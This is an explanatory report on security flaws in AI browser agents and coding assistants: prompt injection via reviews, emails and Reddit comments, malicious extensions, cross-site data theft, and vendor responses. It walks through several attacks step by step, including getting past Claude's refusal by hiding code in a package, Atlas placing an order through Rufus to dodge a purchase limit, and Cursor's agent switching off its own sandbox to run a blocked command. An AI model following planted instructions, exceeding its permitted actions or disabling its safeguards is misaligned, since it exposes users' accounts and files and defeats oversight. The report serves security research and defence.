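Anthropic treated ClaudeBleed, the forged click and ThisBash as real problems it was already tracking, and didn't use this defence against the reports. Google and Microsoft fixed the BragJack flaws in their browsers, and Google paid $7,000 for the report of the Chrome flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Vendors don't usually pay for reports of attacks they think add nothing to an existing compromise.

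Weizman concedes that a malicious extension is already a serious compromise, but argues that permission to interact with a website shouldn't let an extension run commands on a computer. The strength of this argument depends on how much the agent lets the extension do that it couldn't do already.

| Attack | What the extension needs | What it gains through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBleed | A script on claude.ai | Actions in the user's mail, files and code repositories |
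| Forged click | A script on claude.ai | Nine fixed tasks, subject to the approval mode |
| BragJack in Chrome | Permission to change pages and network requests | Local files, page contents and screenshots |
| BragJack in Comet | Permission to change pages and network requests | Local files, browsing history, screenshots and use of the agent |
| ThisBash | A script on claude.ai, with Dispatch turned on | Commands on the computer |

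For ClaudeBleed, the objection is strongest when the extension already has access to every site, because the extension can then read and send the user's mail without Claude. It is much weaker when the extension can run only on claude.ai, because Chrome's permissions are supposed to block that extension from the user's mail, but it can get access through Claude. The objection fails for ThisBash with either kind of extension, since even access to every site doesn't normally let an extension run commands on the computer.

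By the same standard, Anthropic has a better case about the Cowork sandbox. A program already running on the user's computer can normally read the user's files and use the network, so controlling a virtual machine on the same computer adds less to what it can already do.

The argument also depends on people installing hostile extensions, which they do fairly often. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov found 30 extensions, all run by one operation, that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users. The Chrome Web Store had featured several of them. The operators could change the extensions' behavior from a remote server after installation, so a review of the code in the store couldn't have revealed everything.

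Microsoft investigated another set of fake AI extensions and saw some agentic browsers install them without the user's explicit approval. Well-known extensions can also be unsafe. The Hacker News reported that Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a developer tool with about 1.6 million installations, in July 2026 after researchers found a hidden, dormant data collector in it.

Koi, LayerX and Forever Security all sell protection against these risks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. The campaigns that Zargarov and Microsoft describe collected data directly, without taking over an agent. Weizman reports no real attacks using BragJack or ThisBash. There is good evidence that attackers can get extensions into many browsers and that such an extension could take over an agent, but not that criminals have done both.

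A user can remove most of this risk by running the agent in a browser profile with no other extensions, because an extension installed in one profile doesn't run in another. The user can still sign in there to the sites the agent needs. A separate profile doesn't stop ThisBash if the user also signs in to claude.ai in an everyday profile, so Forever Security advises turning off cross-device Dispatch unless the user needs it.

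Removing hostile extensions doesn't reduce the agent's own access. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs, which vendors can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change.

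## How text on a web page becomes an instruction to the agent

Prompt injection requires only that an attacker put text where the agent will read it, whereas a malicious extension has to get into the user's browser. Suppose the user asks an agent whether buyers of a blue kettle are happy with it, and the agent opens the shop's reviews. One review contains a request for AI assistants to open the user's mail and post a message from it as a new review. A person would find this odd and ignore it, but a model may carry it out.

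### Why the model can't be sure who wrote what

At each step, the model receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the earlier steps and the captured page as one sequence of tokens. It uses the whole sequence to choose the next action, so a sentence in a review on the page can affect that action just as a sentence from the user can.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and AI companies train their models to give the user priority. This training makes the model likely to favour the user, but if the model still treats a review as a request, nothing in the sequence stops it. Google (2026), in its security guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP, says safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model itself, because models are probabilistic.

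The browser enforces the same-origin policy in code, without relying on a judgement of this kind. It checks its own record of each page's origin, which the page can't rewrite. But the marks around a page's text in a token sequence are also tokens, so an attacker can try to imitate them. Google gives the example of a developer who wraps untrusted text, such as a review, in a pair of tags. If an attacker guesses the closing tag and puts it in a review, the rest of the review appears to be outside the tags.

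*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, expresses the problem as a formula for agents that work from screenshots. In simplified form:

```
a = π(p, h, x)
```

Here `a` is the agent's next action and `π` is the model. The model has three inputs: `p`, the system prompt and the user's request; `h`, the earlier screenshots and actions; and `x`, the current screenshot. An attacker who controls only a web page can't edit `p`, but can change `x` so that the model chooses an action the attacker wants. The formula doesn't limit how `x` may influence the action, so a screenshot can supply instructions as well as facts. Because `h` contains earlier screenshots, text from a page the agent has already left can also affect its actions several steps later.

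### Jailbreaks, script attacks and fraud

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, used both in an attack on Claude in Chrome. Its researchers injected instructions into the victim's copy of Claude through an email. They also jailbroke their own copy, persuading it to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming that the puzzle was fake.

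A script attack puts code into a page, and the browser runs that code as written. A prompt injection may contain no code, and it works only if the model follows it. Attackers can combine the two. In ShadowPrompt, a script delivered a prompt to Claude's extension. Zenity used a prompt to make Claude run a script.

Ordinary fraud misleads the agent with false facts. If the agent buys a kettle that a dishonest shop will never send, it has done what the user asked, but with bad information. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "injection" more broadly, to include planting false information in the chat history. Distinguishing false information from instructions is still useful, because checking facts may expose a false price but won't stop an agent from following an instruction to open the user's email.

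Some cases fall between fraud and prompt injection. Suppose the shop's checkout page claims that the shop has emailed the user a code needed to complete the order. Many honest shops do this, but here the code in the inbox came from the user's bank, and the agent fetches it and types it into the shop's page. The false claim about the checkout procedure might fool a person too. It also added a step to the agent's task, so it worked as an instruction. It is reasonable to call this prompt injection, although a filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI would miss it.

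OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and Fortune (2025) quotes its view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison suits the false checkout page better than the kettle review, because people know that a review's writer has no authority over them, and a scammer would first have to overcome that knowledge.

### Where an attacker can put the text

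An attacker can put instructions on a site without owning it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, user reviews, and frames from other companies as sources of injections. Emails and calendar invitations are easier to aim at one person, because anyone with the user's address can send them. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an attack on Comet that began when the user asked the agent to accept a meeting invitation containing hidden instructions.

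Whether the text reaches the model depends on how the agent captures the page:

| Where the text is | In an accessibility snapshot? | In a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible review, comment, email or invitation | Yes | Yes, if it is in the part of the page captured |
| Text in the same colour as its background | Yes | No, unless a slight difference remains |
| Text positioned outside the visible area | Usually | No |
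| Text that the page's code removes from display | No | No |
| Comments in the page's source code | No | No |
| Words inside an image | No | Yes |
| Written description attached to an image | Yes | No |
| WebMCP tool descriptions and outputs | No, they arrive separately | No, they arrive separately |

An agent that reads the page's source code may also receive the source comments and the text removed from display.

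Snapshots describe the parts of a page but don't record who wrote each one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints the accessibility tree of a forum page that contains an injection. The attacker's text is in the same list as the site's search box and its "Home" and "Log in" links. The tree distinguishes links from plain text, but both the forum's owner and a stranger can write plain text.

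Screenshots leave out much of a page's hidden text but include words in images. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an attack of this type on SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. A model first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action. A second model call then uses the page's HTML to find the right button or field. The attack targets only the first stage. If it succeeds, the second stage looks for the element the attacker wanted. Scanning the HTML for suspicious text doesn't reveal the attack, because the HTML is unchanged.

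A screenshot can contain text that people can't see. In October 2025, Brave demonstrated attacks using such text against Comet and other AI browsers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, noted that Brave's report left it unclear whether the companies had fixed the flaws.

An agent that combines snapshots with screenshots, as Vardanyan's does, lets attackers use either route. In a small test, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) added screenshots to an agent's accessibility trees. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 105 trials with screenshots and 9 of 104 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The tree carried the injected text in both conditions, so the test suggests that seeing the page didn't help the model notice the deception. It doesn't show how an agent with only screenshots would perform.

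The text may be in the browsing history rather than on the current page. Zenity found that a single click on a link could plant false entries in the history that some agents later treated as facts about the user. The entries stay until the user clears the history.

### Tools that a site offers through WebMCP

With WebMCP, a shop could offer an agent a tool for searching its products, so the agent wouldn't have to find the search box. In August 2026, Chrome was running an origin trial of WebMCP, which let websites test the feature before its general release. Google (2026) warned that WebMCP could still change.

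*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a presentation by a Microsoft employee, describes two ways to inject a prompt through these tools. A dishonest site can put instructions in a tool's name or description. The model needs the description to decide whether to use the tool, so it may read the attacker's text without calling it. An honest site can also pass on an attacker's text in a tool's output. If the kettle shop offers a tool that returns reviews, the output will include the malicious review.

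In guidance updated in September 2026, Google advises websites to attach hints to their tools. One hint marks output that may contain text from strangers, such as reviews. Another marks actions with serious consequences, such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. A third marks tools that only read information.

These hints should help on honest sites, because the shop knows which of its tools return reviews. They offer little protection against a dishonest site, which can leave out the warnings or describe a purchasing tool as read-only. Google tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise. That is a sensible default when a hint is missing, but it doesn't protect an agent from a site that lies about its tools.

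WebMCP limits which other websites can use a site's tools. By default, only agents can use them, and the site must name any other origin that may call them. This protects the tools from scripts on other sites, but an agent that has read a malicious page can still use them.

### A Reddit comment takes over Comet

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, is Brave's own account of its 2025 attack on Comet. It differs from Vardanyan's summary in presenting white text and source comments only as examples of where an attacker might hide instructions. In the demonstration, the researchers put the instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it.

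The user opened the Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The agent then followed the instructions in the comment:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
2. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The instructions used a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treats as a different host, so the user's existing login didn't apply.
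3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account. After clicking the summary button, the user had done nothing else.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then tested Comet again, found that this kind of attack could still work, and sent Perplexity another report.

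The apparent success on 13 August shows how hard it is to confirm a fix. Researchers can check that the original text no longer works, but an attacker can reword it in any number of ways. The calendar invitation attack that Zenity (2026) announced in March shows that Comet was still open to prompt injection months later.

Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

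### PleaseFix on Claude in Chrome

Zenity calls its attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their computer. In a PleaseFix attack, the agent carries out the harmful step, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade a person. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas.

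Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which the user asked Claude to summarize their latest emails. One email looked like a friendly invitation to coffee, but it also contained hidden text, instructions inside an image, and passages that imitated the structure of a conversation with Claude. Claude treated the hidden request as legitimate and used its tool for running JavaScript in web pages.

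Claude refused to run code that looked harmful. The researchers got around this by publishing the harmful code as a software package and asking Claude to generate a random identifier with it, a request that looked harmless. The package returned an identifier, as Claude expected, but also ran the harmful code.

The code copied the inbox through the user's open session and sent it to the researchers' server. In further demonstrations, it shared the user's Google Drive files with the researchers and helped them take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude's website. The user still received the summary they had asked for.

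The JavaScript tool also ran in "Ask before acting" mode, because it didn't need approval for each site. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls the attack zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything. That is accurate for the inbox theft, but for Google Drive, Zenity's method had Claude add the site to a plan, which the user then approved. The plan looked reasonable, but a careful user could have asked why summarizing emails required access to Drive.

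Zenity first reported the problem on 27 December 2025. Anthropic's reporting programme closed the report a month later as "Informative", a label for reports that don't lead to a fix. It closed a second report, about account takeover, as a duplicate, and Anthropic said that report was ineligible for the programme. In August 2026, Zenity and SecurityWeek described the weaknesses as unpatched.

### PleaseFix on ChatGPT Atlas

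In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment the researchers planted under the post led Atlas to their website. The site presented several tasks as sign-up steps, including sending messages in what it claimed was a practice version of WhatsApp. Atlas opened the user's real WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact.

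As with the false checkout page, the attackers presented their instructions as steps needed to finish the user's task, which gave the model a reason to treat their goal as part of the user's. Zenity calls this method "intent collision".

Atlas was harder to trick than Comet. It rejected Zenity's first page, which plainly listed the instructions, as a hacking demonstration. It also had an injection filter, a check on visits to sensitive sites, and a rule to ask before sending messages. The researchers got past all of these by changing the page's wording, language and layout.

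In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the researchers', but it did not press the final purchase button. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to make it do so and concluded that the limit was in the software, outside the model's control. Atlas instead placed the order by asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which the limit did not cover.

OpenAI received the report on 11 January 2026 and acknowledged the risk on 17 February. It hadn't released a patch when Zenity published the attack, and Zenity argues that no simple patch is possible, because the agent's purpose is to read pages and act on them. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, so its users would be at risk for only a few more days. The article also says that some of the companies behind the five agents released patches, while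 others said that their products were working as intended.

### BioShocking and the false game

In June 2026, LayerX published BioShocking, an attack named after the video game *BioShock*, in which a character accepts a false version of reality. The user opened a malicious page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learned that normal rules didn't apply in the puzzle.

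In the last step, the agent followed an instruction to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to a GitHub repository (a store of program code) that the user could access through work. The agent copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the attacker as its answer. LayerX used a test file, so no real credentials were at risk.

The attack worked on Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension and the smaller products Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX says the method could make an agent carry out any command, including installing malware, but has only demonstrated copying credentials.

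BioShocking is harder to classify than the Comet attack because the user had asked the agent to play the game, and playing it meant following instructions on the page. A rule against following any page's instructions would have prevented the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from playing the game. The agent needed to recognise that a user asking it to solve a puzzle could not have meant for it to copy a password from a work account. False premises are also common in jailbreaks, but this one came from a web page, and the user was the victim.

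The underlying cause of the attack is that the page and the user's instructions reach the agent as a single stream of text (The Hacker News, 2026). The game also seems to have mattered, because LayerX found that the agents stopped applying their usual safety rules once they had accepted it.

LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the three smaller companies on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed it, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the smaller companies didn't respond. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX found didn't work. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported that the trick still worked on most of the products.

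### What attackers have tried on real websites

Brave, Zenity and LayerX each proved that an attack was possible against the product version they tested. None of them reported how many attempts failed, so we can't tell from their demonstrations how often an attack would succeed. Success can depend on small details that an attacker doesn't know, such as the size of the victim's screen. Zenity noticed that Atlas was much more likely to continue on a small laptop screen than on a large monitor, because it checked only the part of the page on the screen.

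To find out whether criminals use prompt injection, Google's threat researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages each month. They looked for phrases typical of these attacks, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Many of the early matches were articles about prompt injection.

Most of the genuine injections Google found were pranks or attempts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents away. Some were helpful, such as requests to include certain context in a summary. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's computer. Google considered these simple and unlikely to succeed, and found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers had published.

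The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent many pages or only a few. The archive also leaves out most social media, where Brave and Zenity planted their comments, and the search could miss injections with unusual wording.

Other researchers have found clearer signs of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns, one that used fake software documentation to run a payment scam and another that imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search results so agents would find them, and hid instructions where people wouldn't see them.

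Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page that used prompt injection to try to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The attack shows that attackers use the technique, but it is limited evidence about browser agents because it targeted a company's review system.

The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections with aims including financial fraud and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) concludes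 that prompts aimed at AI systems are already on the web and are a growing source of tension between websites and the automated systems that read them.

This is good evidence that people, including some criminals, are trying to influence AI agents. It is much weaker evidence of harm to users, because a page with hidden instructions doesn't show whether any agent followed them. Researchers would need records from the agents or reports from victims to establish that.

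Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani argues that browser AI becomes more dangerous as it gains abilities, and that an agent that can only summarise is low-risk. But asking for a summary is not low-risk if the agent can do other things. Comet's user asked only for a summary, but the agent could also open Gmail and post on Reddit.

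## How an agent weakens the separation between sites and from the computer

The Reddit comment that misled Comet obtained a password from the user's Gmail, even though the same-origin policy prevents scripts on Reddit from reading Gmail. The same can happen with any two sites. The policy prevents the malicious shop's script from reading the user's mail, but an agent can open the mail and also type in the shop's page. If text on the shop's page misleads the agent into copying the mail into that page, the shop gets mail that its script could not read.

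The theft works only if the agent can read the mail, can send something to the shop, and follows the instructions in the shop's text.

### Can developers remove one of the conditions?

Developers can limit reading in code, for example by giving the model only the text of the page the user is looking at. The agent then can't leak the user's email, but it also can't search it for an order number.

An agent that can't fill in forms can still leak data if it can open web addresses, because an address can contain the stolen text and the attacker's server can record the addresses it receives.

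Developers have the least control over whether the model follows instructions in the shop's text. If a product lets its agent both read the user's mail and send data to the shop, only the model's resistance to prompt injection protects the user.

The browser still applies the same-origin policy to every script when a user chooses to let an agent work across sites. However, the agent makes a new decision at every step, based partly on the text it reads, so text on a shop's page can influence what it does on other sites. People give password managers similar access, but a password manager's code determines which password goes to which site, and a shop can't change that code by publishing a review.

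Trail of Bits exploited weak isolation in several agentic browsers and found that the attacks resembled cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. Browser makers and web developers spent many years building defences against both.

### How the University of Washington tested seven products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested the latest stable versions of seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it click and type.

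Researchers built harmless pages about a person named Alice and asked each agent which animals she liked. One page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it, from a different site, said that she liked horses. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. A page in another tab mentioned koalas, to test whether the agent read other tabs. Another line changed from cows to pigs when a cookie was present, which showed whether the agent saw the page as the logged-in user would.

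Other tests checked whether the agent could read hidden text or what the user had typed, whether it would type or run JavaScript itself, and whether it carried information from one chat to another. The researchers also put up a page telling agents to type certain words, then asked the agent to do whatever the page specified. This is a mild test of prompt injection because the user has asked the agent to follow the page's instructions.

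| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads open tabs from other sites | Reads what the user typed | Types when the user asks | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes, except passwords | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including passwords | Yes | Yes |
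| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, except passwords | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including passwords | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes, except passwords | No |

All the products could see pages as the logged-in user saw them, though Atlas could do so in Agent Mode only after the researchers turned on its logged-in setting. Only Claude ran its own JavaScript in pages, including inside frames from other sites.

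A "yes" in the table is stronger evidence than a "no". The researchers recorded a "yes" if the agent did something even once. Otherwise, they tried at least three more times in new chats, but they often couldn't tell whether the software had blocked the action or the model had declined it. A model that declines a simple request may agree to a better-worded one.

Firefox's limit is clearly in the software. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt that contains the outer page's text but nothing from the frames, and shows this prompt to the user. The limit in Atlas without Agent Mode is less certain. Atlas sometimes included text from frames in its summaries in early experiments, but consistently left it out in the later, official tests.

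The column on open tabs makes some agents look more restricted than they are. It covers tabs the user has already opened, but an agent that can navigate can open a site itself. Comet failed to read a tab from another site in this test, yet it opened Gmail in Brave's attack.

### The theft from ChatGPT Atlas

The researchers demonstrated a complete transfer of data between sites only on Atlas in Agent Mode. It worked as follows:

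1. The user opened the attacker's page, which contained a frame from another site, and asked for a summary.
2. Text on the attacker's page told the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form.
3. Atlas read the frame and typed the summary, including the frame's text, into the form.
4. The form submitted itself and sent the text to the attacker's server.

The attack also worked in the other direction, with a malicious frame stealing text from the page around it. This version is more worrying because ordinary pages are full of frames from other companies, mostly advertisements. A malicious advertisement on an honest shop's order page could use the agent to collect the customer's address. A malicious page has fewer opportunities to steal from a frame, since many sensitive sites don't allow other sites to frame them, and browsers often withhold the cookies that would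 make the frame show private data.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The researchers describe their injection as simplified, and they stole only invented text from their own pages. Their test shows that Atlas would carry text from one site to another and send it off, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could make it do so against the user's wishes.

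Even so, OpenAI's reason for declining looks weak. Zenity had reported its attacks on Atlas before the Washington tests began, so OpenAI already had evidence of the part of the attack it said was missing.

### Products that met the preconditions

Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet could all read frames from other sites and type into pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that these three agents meet the preconditions for the same theft, but didn't carry it out on any of them. All three refused to follow the test page's instructions, and the researchers didn't try to develop a more persuasive injection.

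Zenity has since hijacked all three agents by other methods, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Someone could therefore probably complete the frame attack on them, though the companies may have changed how their agents handle frames since the winter.

The same preconditions would let a page change another site as well as read from it. In one test, instructions in an embedded frame led Claude to use JavaScript to add the words "Summary Done!" to the surrounding page. Claude asked for confirmation first, and the researcher answered "Yes". The test shows that Claude can change another site's page, but not that a page can get it to do so without the user's agreement.

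Chat memory can also carry false information between sites, even without a prompt injection. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet what Alice liked, and it listed seven animals it had read about on different pages. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from earlier pages.

An agent might recognise a fake bank site when the user opens it, but later give the user the site's false phone number as the bank's own. The researchers suggest this attack but did not test it.

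### Vendor responses and later changes

The researchers told every vendor about their findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and responded thoughtfully, while Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper came out.

In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In their milder advice to users from April 2026, they call for caution and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as having more limited agents but stronger security. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported part of the research, but the test results support that judgement, since none of these three agents would type into a page.

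The judgement is now out of date for Edge, which has since added a mode that lets its agent act. CTech lists Copilot in Edge among the agents that Zenity hijacked. Gemini couldn't type into pages at first, but Google released auto browse during the tests, and the researchers updated their results.

OpenAI planned to close Atlas in August, but it hasn't abandoned browser agents. According to *open sesame*, in the newsletter aicentral, OpenAI launched a Chrome extension on 8 May that gives Codex, its coding agent, access to the user's live browser. The newsletter also reports that Claude in Chrome has more than seven million downloads, so designs with broad access are reaching many people.

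### What a deceived agent can reach in three settings

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises people to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to work out the most harm the agent could then do. That harm depends mainly on which browser the agent uses. Suppose the user asks an agent to check the reviews of the blue kettle, and a malicious review completely deceives the agent. In the table, "one shared tab" means a tab in the user's everyday browser, shared through an extension that doesn't limit which sites the tab can open.

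| What the attacker wants | Fresh profile | One shared tab | Whole logged-in profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in the user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's shop account | Only if the user signs in during the task | Yes, if signed in | Yes, if signed in |
| The user's mail | No | Yes, by opening the mail site in the shared tab | Yes |
| A half-completed form in another tab | No | No | Yes |
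| A poorly protected local service | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

In the fresh profile, the agent follows the instruction to open the mail site but finds only a login page. It can still harm the user by recommending a bad kettle or by sending the shop personal details from the user's request, such as the name and address of the person the kettle is for. It could also open a page that attacks a program on the same computer, as in AutoJack, unless Chrome's local network prompt or a container stops the attack.

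If the user shares a single tab showing a shop's site, the agent can still open the user's mail in that tab, as with Playwright's extension. The user might notice the change, but only if they are watching. A tool that kept the tab on the shop's site would protect the mail but not everything else, because the shop's page may contain frames from several other companies. The theft from Atlas also took place within a single tab.

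The mail account is the most valuable target because many other sites send login codes and password resets there. An attacker who can read the mail may be able to take over accounts that the user hasn't opened in this browser for months.

For most accounts, the biggest increase in risk comes from sharing the first tab. Access to the whole profile also exposes whatever is in the other tabs, including a tax form the user hasn't submitted or a password typed into a login page. It also makes theft harder to notice, since the agent can work in a background tab.

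### EMBRACE and the browsers inside coding assistants

Browsers also separate web pages from the computer by running each page in a sandbox, so the shop's script can't open the user's files or start programs. Some AI coding assistants have a built-in browser, which developers use to preview a website they are building or to let the agent read documentation. In some of these browsers, the separation is weaker.

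On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, the company behind BragJack, published flaws in five such products under the name EMBRACE. In the German article *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) calls the study partly advertising but considers its technical details well documented.

The study tested whether each product enforced three ordinary browser rules: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file open in the browser can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, one of these rules failed in every product.

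| Product | What went wrong | What the user had to do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page got the agent to run a command | Press Enter to approve it | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page chose the address in the address bar | Believe the false address and sign in | Fixed on 13 October |
| OpenAI Codex | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Click a link from the assistant | Open |
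| VS Code | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Click a link from the assistant | Open |
| Claude Desktop | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Click a link from the assistant | No longer open |

The file theft began with a project that looked like an ordinary financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set up the project, and the assistant offered a link to one of its HTML files. When the developer clicked the link, the file searched the disk without showing anything unusual.

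Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted local pages to the project's folder, but neither restricted what a page's web workers, which are scripts that run in the background, could read. Codex had no folder limit. On the researchers' Mac, the attack found its targets through hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. It then collected SSH keys, which give access to servers, and tokens for publishing software.

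The Copilot flaw let a page show GitHub's login address above a fake login form. Copilot checked only that the displayed text looked like a web address. The agent's list of open tabs also showed the false address, so asking the agent which site was open wouldn't have helped the user.

### Cursor's agent turns off its own sandbox

Cursor was the only one of the five where the attack depended on the model's decisions. The malicious page showed the developer a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve the request with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command, so the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. In the test, the command opened the calculator, but an attacker could have started any program with the developer's permissions.

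Help Net Security reports that the agent turned off the sandbox although nothing in the malicious page told it to. The agent apparently treated the sandbox as an obstacle to a task it had permission to finish, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found nothing about the sandbox to block. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) overstates the page's role when it describes malicious pages as persuading agents to disable their own safeguards.

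The attack doesn't work every time, and the result depends on the model. But a sandbox that the agent can turn off offers little protection once someone has deceived the agent. Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after Forever Security reported it, but didn't reply to the researchers.

### SneakPeek in Claude Code Desktop

Another security team, Noma Labs, found a similar way to steal files from Claude Code Desktop and named it SneakPeek. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* explains that the attacker hides JavaScript in an HTML report inside a public code project. When a developer downloads the project and asks Claude to review or edit the report, Claude Code displays the file in its preview pane, and the script runs without a further request for permission.

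According to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*, the application's preview pane used a policy to block scripts in files smaller than 256 KB. The application saved larger files to disk and opened them from there, where neither that policy nor the filter against reading local files worked properly. An attacker could therefore get around both protections by making the report larger than 256 KB.

Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10. Its first patch blocked the direct way of reading files, but Noma Labs got around the patch with a web worker. Anthropic then released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1, which Cybersecurity360 dates to August.

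### Why Anthropic and Microsoft declined the EMBRACE reports

Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever Security's reports about stolen files, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt where developers choose whether to trust a project's folder before they work in it. Their argument has some merit, because developers often trust a project in order to run its code, and that code can usually read their files anyway.

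Weizman, who wrote the study, replies that an assistant is unusable in a project the developer hasn't trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust". He concludes that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user." This slightly overstates the problem, since a careful developer can still refuse to trust a suspicious project. But someone who agrees to let an assistant work on a financial report probably doesn't expect opening one of its pages to expose the whole disk.

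The companies' own software also counts against their argument. Claude Desktop and VS Code were both designed to keep a page inside its project folder, which would have been pointless if trusting the project meant trusting it with every file. Anthropic's decisions are also hard to reconcile. It declined the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepted the one Noma Labs filed the next day, although both described an HTML file in a project that could read the rest of the disk. OpenAI hadn't replied to Forever Security's 27 July report about Codex.

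These file thefts can happen without an AI model making a bad decision, and the underlying weakness is older than coding assistants. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) describes serious flaws in two Microsoft extensions for VS Code, one for previewing web pages and one for viewing code analysis results. Each could let an attacker steal all of a developer's local files. A malicious website could take SSH keys while one of the extensions ran in the background.

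The assistant makes such a flaw easier to exploit. It reads the attacker's setup instructions and offers the dangerous file as a link, or opens the preview itself, as in SneakPeek. A developer who would hesitate to open an unfamiliar file may click a link from their own assistant. For teams that use Codex or VS Code, Weizman recommends listing every project that each computer trusts and checking the HTML files in those projects for the attack.

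## What attack success rates show about browser agents

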